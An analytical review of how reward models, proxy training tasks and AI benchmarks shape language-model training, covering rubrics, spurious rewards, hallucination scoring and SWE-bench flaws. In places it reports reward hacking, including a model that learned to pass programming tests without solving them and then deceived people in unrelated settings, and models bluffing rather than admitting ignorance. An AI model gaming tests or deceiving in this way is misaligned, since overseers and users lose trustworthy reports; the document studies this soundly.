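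Despite these findings, reward models are still hard to choose. Shang and colleagues adjusted the measure of accuracy to ignore errors that their theory classifies as harmless. They then trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

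### Where accuracy predicts well

Accuracy is a much better guide when the reward model only selects outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. The spread and bunched reward models would always pick the same letter from any given set. If the initial policy wrote 16 letters, at least one would be A about 15 per cent of the time, and both reward models would then pick A. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better at best-of-N than a perfectly accurate one.

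*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to find the one good answer among four. The paper also tested 113 reward models on best-of-N selection, where each chose among 16 answers from a fixed policy on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. *PRMB* (2026) reports a weaker relation for counselling dialogues. Rankings on RewardBench 2 correlated 0.63 with best-of-N results, and rankings on a benchmark made for counselling correlated 0.70. But the study judged results by how closely the chosen replies resembled a counsellor's, a crude measure of good counselling.

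Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a policy. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. The exceptions were reward models built from a different line of models than the policy, or trained on different prompts than the policy was. Some of these had top benchmark scores but did little to improve the policy. This fits the theorem that the best reward model depends on the policy, although the cause could be low variance or poor accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model rather than use the finished reward model.

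These training results may make the reward models look slightly better than they are, because Malik and colleagues report each policy at its best point during training. A reward model that later led to reward hacking could still look good. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tracked policies throughout training with three reward models that did about equally well at best-of-N. With two of them, the policy soon deteriorated through reward hacking. Some newer work is more optimistic about benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims that its scores correlate much more strongly than those of other benchmarks with both best-of-N and training results.

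### The right choice for the wrong reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. It compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks, by using each to train the same policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

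The written reasons suggest why. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a reward model compares a sympathetic reply with a clinical one. It correctly chose the sympathetic reply, but explained that the reply's bulleted list made it easier to read. A policy trained on such choices could learn to write lists. Another language model, Gemini-3-Pro, compared the reasons with reference explanations it had produced itself. Depending on the benchmark, 37 to 62 per cent of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, as did 20 to 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

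Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the stated reason for it was also sound. This stricter score correlated between 0.92 and 0.96 with the trained policies' average results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The high correlations are tentative because they come from a handful of reward models, some of which the researchers had trained to give better reasons. A stated reason may also differ from what determined the choice.

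Their training experiments give more direct support. Training two reward models to make more correct choices barely changed the average scores of the policies trained with them, which went from 58.1 to 57.6 with the smaller reward model and from 59.1 to 59.4 with the larger. When the researchers also rewarded sound reasons, the averages were 59.7 and 61.7. But the policy that averaged 61.7 improved on its starting point in only three tests, all of general conversation. On the other five, which covered mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions, it scored slightly lower than before training.

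## Checkable substitutes for open-ended work: training experiments

When a reward model grades essays, its errors affect training directly. Developers can avoid those errors by using questions that a program can grade, but the model then trains on a substitute for the work that matters. Researchers test whether this helps by training a model on the substitute and measuring its performance on the target work.

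### Learning to write by choosing

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on writing and chat, using their A-or-B questions, in which the policy picks the better of two answers. They made about 20,000 of them from public collections of preference data, and dropped any that the model already got right more than 85 per cent of the time.

Their main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. For comparison, they trained another copy by reinforcement learning with a reward model, using the same number of examples and the same amount of computation. They trained a further copy with direct preference training, which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, without scoring any new answers. They then tested every copy on seven benchmarks that don't involve choosing between answers: three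 of general chat, two of creative writing and two of following instructions.

| Training of the 14B reasoning model | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None of the above | 32.66 |
| Direct preference training | 33.77 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 37.47 |
| Two-option questions, plus a small reward-model term | 40.76 |

The new method added 8.1 points, while the reward model added 4.8. A related 32-billion-parameter model averaged only 34.43 without the training. Direct preference training also learns from preference pairs, so its poor result suggests that how a model uses the pairs matters a lot.

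The other two models gained less. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters beat the reward-model baseline by 2.30 points in the results table, although the paper's introduction gives 2.6. A 14B model that does not write out its thinking beat it by only 0.50. Zhang and colleagues averaged four evaluation runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from chance differences between training runs, so the 0.50 lead may well be due to chance. Perhaps the method mostly improves written reasoning, which this model does not produce.

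The average is a little odd because the benchmarks use different scales. MT-Bench, one of the chat benchmarks, is scored out of 10, while the instruction-following benchmarks are scored as percentages. Improving by a tenth of the scale on MT-Bench raises the average by 0.14 points, while the same improvement on an instruction-following benchmark raises it by 1.4 points.

### The reward model that stayed in

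Zhang and colleagues first trained on the choices alone. They report that the model's reasoning on open-ended tasks improved but that the length of its responses collapsed. This is unsurprising, since a single letter is a complete answer to a two-option question and the reward gives no reason to write a second paragraph. (Their chart compares lengths during training, where short answers are what the questions ask for, so it can't show how short the model's essays became.)

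They therefore added a second term to the objective:

*J* = average of *F* over the two-option questions + 0.1 × average of *R* over a small set of prompts.

*F* is 1 for the right letter and 0 for the wrong one, and *R* is a reward model's score for a full response. The small set had roughly 1,000 prompts, 5 per cent of a collection of about 20,000. So the model that averaged 40.76 had also been trained to write full responses, which a reward model scored.

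The results table doesn't separate the effect of the small reward-model term from that of the choices, because it has no benchmark scores for a model trained on either one alone. The term may matter a lot. Going by the table's labels, two versions of the method that differ only in where those prompts came from averaged 35.60 and 40.76. That 5.16-point difference is larger than the 3.29-point lead over the reward-model baseline, and the weaker version scored below the baseline.

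The 1,000 reward-model prompts might explain the better result, even though the baseline had about twenty times as many. Razin and colleagues found that gains from a reward model can level off and then reverse as training goes on, so a model that gets a little of this training might do better than one that gets a lot. Training a copy on the 1,000 prompts alone would show whether they explain the result, and would take fairly little compute.

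The choices also give a noisier training signal than most checkable tasks. A model that guesses picks the right letter half the time, so about eight of its 16 attempts at a question earn full reward by chance. In an example in the paper's appendix, from training on choices alone, the model compares two ways of making herb tea. Its reasoning and closing explanation both favour the first answer, but the letter it gives is B. If B was the stored answer, this response earned full reward despite arguing that B was worse. A single example can't show how often this happened.

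Language models also judge the responses on five of the seven benchmarks. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so Zhang and colleagues checked word counts and found that their model's responses were about as long as those of the reward-model baseline. This check doesn't rule out biases unrelated to length. If the people or models who labelled the preference pairs and the judges both favoured warm openings and tidy headings, a model could learn to score higher without writing any better. The researchers warn in their discussion of risks that preference data and judges may share biases.

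Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that judges' scores can shift with details such as the order of the options or the position of the instructions, sometimes by as much as the gains reported in papers. The two instruction-following benchmarks avoid this problem because a program can check, for example, whether a poem ends with the required phrase. Human readers who did not know which model wrote which piece would be a better check on the writing.

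Zhang and colleagues have therefore shown that training on a mixture of choosing and a little marked writing can produce better writing than training on marked writing alone, at least as scored by model judges, but not that choosing teaches a model to write.

### Practice in mathematics

Mathematics is a much more common training proxy, and it resembles most of the work people want from language models even less. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways and tested them on other tasks. This model had been trained on a large body of text but not yet to act as an assistant.

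One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts. Here the texts were a larger model's worked solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Each figure in the table is an average across four benchmarks.

| | Before training | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
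|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores it gives average 51.0.)

The two training methods improved mathematics performance by similar amounts but had opposite effects on tasks that need little reasoning. What a model learns from a proxy therefore depends on how it practises as well as on the questions. The same was true of the New York geometry class, whose students could have prepared for their examination by solving problems instead of memorising twelve proofs.

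To look for the cause, Huan and colleagues compared how much training had changed each copy. They asked both to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The original model would have ranked only 14 word fragments differently in the reinforcement-learning copy's email, compared with 158 in the imitating copy's response. Those 158 included many instances of "wait" and "hmm", which belong in long mathematical reasoning, not an email. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already produces, so it probably disturbs the model's other behavior less than copying someone else's solutions does.

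The gains outside mathematics look less impressive when broken down by benchmark. Scores on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and even further with imitation. Some of that increase may only be because the trained copies learned to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the average gain in other reasoning is 9.5 points for reinforcement learning and 0.9 for imitation. In the last row of the table, more than half of the reinforcement-learning copy's gain comes from one test of questions about conversations. Its score for following instructions, the closest of these benchmarks to open-ended work, went from 69.2 to 70.0. None of the tests requires a piece of writing that has to be judged. This kind of practice seems to have preserved the model's ability to follow instructions, but there is little sign of improvement.

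Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 public models, using a "transferability index" that divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning mostly scored higher. The public models also differ in size, data and much else, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. The index can also be misleading. In the controlled experiment, a second imitating copy, which had learned from shorter solutions without written-out thinking, scored 741.5 per cent for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 per cent for the reinforcement-learning copy. This was mainly because the imitating copy had improved so little in mathematics, which made the divisor tiny.

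### Marking open answers with a checklist

A developer can also keep the open-ended task and try to make the marking more like a check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave every question its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One language model wrote the rubric from a reference answer, and another judged the policy's responses against it. Each judgement is narrower than "how good is this answer?", though it is still made by a model rather than verified by a program.

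One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast can harm him. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, the reward is

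*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight *w*ⱼ is 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a response uses the right formula and the patient's figures and notes how severe his condition is, but recommends the full 780 at once. It meets criteria worth 2.0 out of 5.3, so it earns 0.38 for advice that could hurt him. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, so it can give such a response the lowest mark. That version did better overall.

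Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of reward by training copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical prompts. They tested the copies on 1,000 other prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark for which doctors wrote the marking criteria. All the rubrics in this table use the single overall mark.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
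| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. The weakest rubric method scored only 0.3 points higher than marking with a reference answer. On 1,000 prompts, that difference is too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even this method was significantly better. But it scored about the same without needing a reference answer, which is useful where nobody has written one.

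In a related set of runs, rubrics with only the essential criteria led to a score of 34.9 per cent, compared with 37.2 for full rubrics and 38.8 for full rubrics without importance labels. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, also did worse than criteria written for each question. In educational testing terms, leaving out part of the construct did some harm, and the exact weights made little difference.

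OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged the responses in both training and the final test. The doctors' criteria make the test more independent, but a policy could still learn what this judge accepts as meeting a criterion.

This objection applies less to a separate experiment in science. Copies of a model trained on open science questions with rubrics also took GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test marked almost entirely by matching a stored letter. They scored up to 7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than copies trained on marks a judge gave without a rubric (about 37.5 instead of 35, for example). The model practised writing answers and was tested on choosing them, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' design.

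Developers can use more than one kind of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, reports that one group combined checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open questions, and that the mixture beat either kind alone. It also reports that another group used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematics that a check of the final answer would have missed.

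### Does a closer substitute teach more?

If we apply Frederiksen and Collins's preference for direct assessment to models, training on marked open answers should teach writing best, followed by training on choosing between answers, then training on mathematics. No experiment here tests that ranking. The papers differ in their models, data and benchmarks, so only comparisons within each paper are much help.

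These comparisons don't favour training on tasks that resemble the target as clearly as one might expect. Zhang and colleagues' reward-model baseline practised the target task itself, writing full responses, yet it did worse than a model that spent most of its training choosing lettered options. Gunjal and colleagues' reinforcement-learning copies all practised the same task but were marked differently, and their scores ranged from 23.9 to 35.9 per cent. Poor marking can evidently reduce the benefit of practising a good task. A reward model's errors are often systematic, unlike the random disagreements between markers in the formal models, and this makes reward hacking more likely.

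Resemblance may matter more when the proxy is very far from the target. Tu and colleagues describe work by Cheng and colleagues that compared training across several domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved with training in other domains, but logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed training in the domain itself for meaningful gains. The suggested reason is that the text used for initial training contains much less material of these kinds. If so, whether training on a proxy carries over to the target depends partly on what the model has already learned about the target.

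Puzzles and games are attractive as proxies because a program can generate an endless supply of them and check the outcomes. But Cheng and colleagues' result concerns learning to do puzzles, and it is little evidence of whether that learning carries over to other work. A model that learns to plan several moves ahead in a game might also get better at planning a report, or it might only get better at the game. To find out, a developer would have to train a model on the game and then judge the reports it writes.

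Even a very close proxy can teach less than it seems to. Tu and colleagues cite research on training models to obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Models tended to overfit to the small set of constraints they had practised. The researchers exposed this with 58 new constraints, which served as an audit test. Training on checkable constraints did still improve obedience to new ones.

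Developers could also make multiple-choice tasks from ordinary text, without any preference data. They could remove a paragraph from a published report, have a language model write three false replacements, and ask the policy which of the four belongs there. Reports are plentiful and the right answer is known. The policy might learn to follow the argument, which a good writer also has to do, or it might learn to recognise the other model's style and pick the paragraph without it. That shortcut would raise scores quickly, much as pupils' scores rise when they learn that the correct sentence is usually the shortest.

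### Gains from meaningless rewards

Huan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with imitation and with no training. Neither comparison shows that the model improved because the rewards were correct. This became a serious worry in 2025, when Shao and colleagues published *Spurious Rewards*. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math, from the same family as Huan and colleagues' model, could improve substantially on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or wrong.

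*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three rewards of this kind. A random reward gives each response 1 or 0 by coin toss. An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. The third rewards responses that match the model's most common answer, in cases where that answer is wrong. A model could not learn how to solve a problem from any of these rewards, so a rise in scores must have come from something it could already do or knew.

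Memory is one possible explanation. If a model's pretraining text included benchmark problems, later training might make it more likely to recall the answers, whatever the rewards were. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results to this kind of data contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also supports this explanation and tries to locate the model layers involved. For those tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which is reasonable only if real learning explains few such cases. Tu and colleagues recommend the simpler check of showing a model the beginning of a benchmark problem and seeing whether it can supply the rest.

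The training algorithm can also make likely words more likely, even when the rewards are random. Random rewards push each word's probability up about as often as down, but the pushes may not cancel, because most algorithms limit how far a single update can move a probability and the limits don't affect all words equally. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, kept the ratio of new to old probability between 0.8 and 1.24. A word with a probability of 1 per cent can then rise only to 1.24 per cent. A word at 90 per cent can't reach the upper limit, because 1.24 times 0.9 is more than 1, but the lower limit still keeps it from falling far.

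*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards with limits of this kind, called clipping. It concludes that such training mainly changes entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, and does not use information in the reward. If a model's most common method is also a good one, using it more consistently will raise the score. The researchers chose training problems that they believed Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, so recall of those problems is unlikely to explain their results. But recall could explain the results of some experiments and the change in entropy those of others.

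A developer who wants to attribute a gain to a proxy therefore needs to compare against a copy trained on the same prompts with random rewards. Suppose reports score an average of 33 before training, 36 after training with random rewards and 41 after training with correct ones. Then only 5 of the 8 points gained depend on the rewards being correct. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this concern applies mainly to the 8.1-point gain over the untrained model. The reward-model copy was also trained with reinforcement learning, so the 3.3-point lead over it already accounts for some general effects of training. A run with random letters would still have been useful, because just reading 20,000 pairs of answers and reasoning about them might change how a model writes.

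### New skill or better use of an old one

Many researchers suspect that RLVR mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 per cent of attempts before training and 90 per cent after. That is a large difference on a single attempt, but with eight attempts the untrained model has a 94 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once (1 − 0.7⁸), so it could evidently solve it already. Tu and colleagues report that gaps between trained and untrained models often shrink when both get the same number of attempts.

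Tu and colleagues also complain that papers frequently don't match the number of attempts, the prompts or the test versions. When they reran published models under standard conditions, two models' scores on a 2024 mathematics competition differed from the reported scores by 7.87 and 6.14 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so 7.87 points is between two and three problems. Some of these papers had averaged over many attempts and others had not, and Tu and colleagues treat the gaps as evidence of how sensitive such tests are.

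Tu and colleagues cite contrary evidence from work that trained a model for longer while limiting how far it could drift from its starting point. The trained model produced solutions that the researchers could not obtain by sampling the original model. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had performed worst.

For many purposes the difference hardly matters, because someone who needs a sound report would rather have a model that writes one nine times in ten than three times in ten. It matters if the untrained model never writes a sound report. A proxy that only makes existing habits more reliable would then not help the model write one, even if it worked well in mathematics.

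### Side effects that the score misses

A reward for correct answers usually gives nothing for admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so the reward favours guessing. Tu and colleagues looked for this effect in factual questions. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose Chinese model, left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, left 81. On questions that both attempted, R1 was right 34.6 per cent of the time and V3 27.5 per cent, and R1's stated confidence was closer to its real accuracy. R1's accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted. Whether R1 is the better model for a user depends partly on how much harm a confident wrong answer does.

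Results for smaller models were worse, but reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. A 14B model from the Qwen family left 1,136 questions unanswered. After supervised fine-tuning on R1's reasoning, it left 102 unanswered, and its accuracy on shared questions fell from 12.5 to 10.5 per cent. A version trained by reinforcement learning left 103 unanswered and had an accuracy of 10.0 per cent. Most of the damage therefore occurs even without a verifiable reward, and Tu and colleagues accept that such costs are not unique to RLVR. Zhang and colleagues started from the fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. It already rarely declined to answer before they trained it, and none of their seven benchmarks is designed to measure whether a model declines when it should.

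Training for long reasoning can cause other problems. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which models became worse at following a required format as their reasoning grew longer. Long written reasoning can also reveal private information from a prompt, and it gives people more ways to get a model to break its safety rules. A benchmark of essay quality would not detect most of these problems.

Reward hacking can also affect a model's behavior outside the task where it was learned. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problems. The model also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming, including by deceiving people. This wider misbehavior was much less common when the training instructions told the model that such shortcuts were acceptable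 in that setting. What the model learned from cheating could therefore depend on what it had been told about it.

This is like finding that pupils who learned to cheat in arithmetic had also begun to lie about their homework. A teacher might notice because she sees the same children all day, but a developer who compares two copies of a model only on the quality of their reports might miss the change. The developer would need to test both copies for honesty as well.

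## Observation of AI benchmarks and what developers train for

Training experiments can show what a model learns from a reward, but not why developers choose the rewards they do. One influence may be the public benchmarks that people use to rank models. High scores bring a developer customers and press coverage, so benchmarks may have washback, as examinations do. Developers would then train for what popular benchmarks score and neglect the rest. Outsiders can inspect the benchmarks and the finished models, but they rarely see how developers decided what to train for.

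### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks help explain why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first part of their explanation concerns a model's initial training on a large body of text. To write only true statements, a model would have to distinguish them from false ones, and no pattern in the text can help it with an arbitrary fact such as a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones. In a simplified case, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong,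 even when the text contains no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance instead. Kalai and colleagues think this training often fails because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One admits that it doesn't know the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The model that guesses scores higher, 64 to 60, although it has made 36 false statements.

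"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the scoring instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may earn less than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers, as the American SAT and several Indian entrance examinations have done. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect

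*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A model that is 80 per cent sure can then expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70 per cent sure can expect to lose 0.2. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67 per cent.) With a penalty of 3, the guesser in the example scores 64 − 108 = −44, and the honest model still scores 60.

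Kalai and colleagues also recommend that benchmarks state the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They recommend changing existing benchmarks because a separate test for hallucination has little influence when most of the others reward guessing.

### What happens when the scoring changes

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes an experiment with four models and 4,326 factual questions. The researchers added a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores without and with the check.

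| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told to make its best guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

(In the middle column the model may not decline, so it uses the check to choose the better of its two answers.)

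As the first column shows, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points. But the scores with and without a penalty imply that it also cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44 per cent of questions to 14 per cent. Once the questions stated the scoring, the check helped every model.

Stating a penalty also changed how the models answered. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 with a penalty of 1 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But the models adjusted too little. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

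This experiment changed only the prompts. It shows that a different scoring rule would give developers a reason to adopt such a check, but not that any developer has trained a model differently because a benchmark changed its rule. Even if they did, the benefit might not reach ordinary users, who rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges. A model could learn to be cautious when told that errors lose 3 points, yet keep giving confident guesses in ordinary conversation.

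One of the paper's examples suggests that developers can resist the pressure. On the same set of questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its accuracy is slightly lower than o4-mini's. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, also points out that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer.

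The usual reward in RLVR also favours guessing, so it is a rival explanation for the behaviour. A model trained with it might bluff even if no public benchmark existed. Developers may have chosen that reward because benchmarks use the same rule or because it is easy to compute, and the finished model would look the same either way.

### Test preparation for models

We have better evidence that developers prepare models for the form of a benchmark. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines training on the test task as using knowledge of what a benchmark asks for when deciding how to train, and distinguishes it from training on the test's actual questions, which is widely regarded as cheating. Some developers' technical reports describe such decisions. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instructions and responses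 in the initial training text, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question-answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixture of training text partly by comparing how models trained on different mixtures did on benchmarks.

To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which had been through initial training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The benchmarks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After adjusting for the amount of computation that went into each model, the researchers found that models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

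The researchers then prepared every model in the same way, training it further on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the groups was small and not statistically significant. Models also changed rank, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, where one of the 56 models moved 21 places.

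An audit test would be hard to find for AI models, because nobody outside a company knows what its models were trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead give every model the same preparation for the test. They compare this to altitude training, which Olympic organisers allowed for everybody after the 1968 Games in Mexico City rather than trying to ban it.

Two further experiments changed the format of the questions but kept their content. The first used ARC and HellaSwag, benchmarks that normally test a model by checking which of several answers it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear lead in this format, but a large lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options. In the second experiment, they removed the lettered options from MMLU, and the newer models' lead disappeared. The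 newer models were therefore probably better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable. Specialists in educational testing would call this effect of format on scores construct-irrelevant variance.

The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. The older models' improvement suggests that the newer ones had already had similar practice, but it doesn't show that either group had learned only the test's style. Testing whether the practice built mathematical skill would require mathematical work unlike GSM8K.

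The adjustment also depends on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that training the same model on different sets of reasoning examples can produce substantially different scores, so the comparison between models may change with the set a researcher picks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable material may be expensive or unavailable for some tasks, and that a developer's private practice data would be difficult to correct for. The models they tested are now old, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models.

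### SWE-bench Verified

Test preparation is only one way a benchmark can lose its meaning. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix bugs in real software and runs tests on the repaired code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describe two separate faults that OpenAI found.

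The first fault was in the items. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could still lose marks on about one problem in six. The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems where faults were more likely.

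The second fault was that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a high score might reflect memorization. The two faults can also combine. If a test requires a function name that the problem never mentions, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that only writes good code.

Neither finding is about what developers build. A benchmark can have faulty items even when nobody trains for it, and its problems can end up in training text by accident because the software is public. Washback would mean, for instance, that developers had trained on thousands of similar repairs and put less work into helping models design or explain a program. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) report a suspicion that developers choose training examples to resemble the benchmark closely, but they present it as something people assume. Such training might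 also make models better at repairing software, a useful skill, but the audit did not measure that.

OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it matters whether others can check its conclusions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that outsiders can't diagnose such problems from total scores, and that researchers should publish each model's response to each question. The paper comes with more than 10 million such responses.

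Faulty scoring would do more damage if a developer also used it as a reward in training. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks. A model trained on that reward could learn that doing nothing is often rewarded.

### Borrowing the vocabulary of validity

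Writers on AI measurement now use many terms from educational testing, chiefly to ask whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Branford and Kraft summarise a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Educational testing similarly neglects evidence about consequences, but AI benchmarks often lack support even for the basic claim about what a score means.

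In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for that missing evidence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, their rankings should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with rankings from benchmarks that measure something else (discriminant validity).

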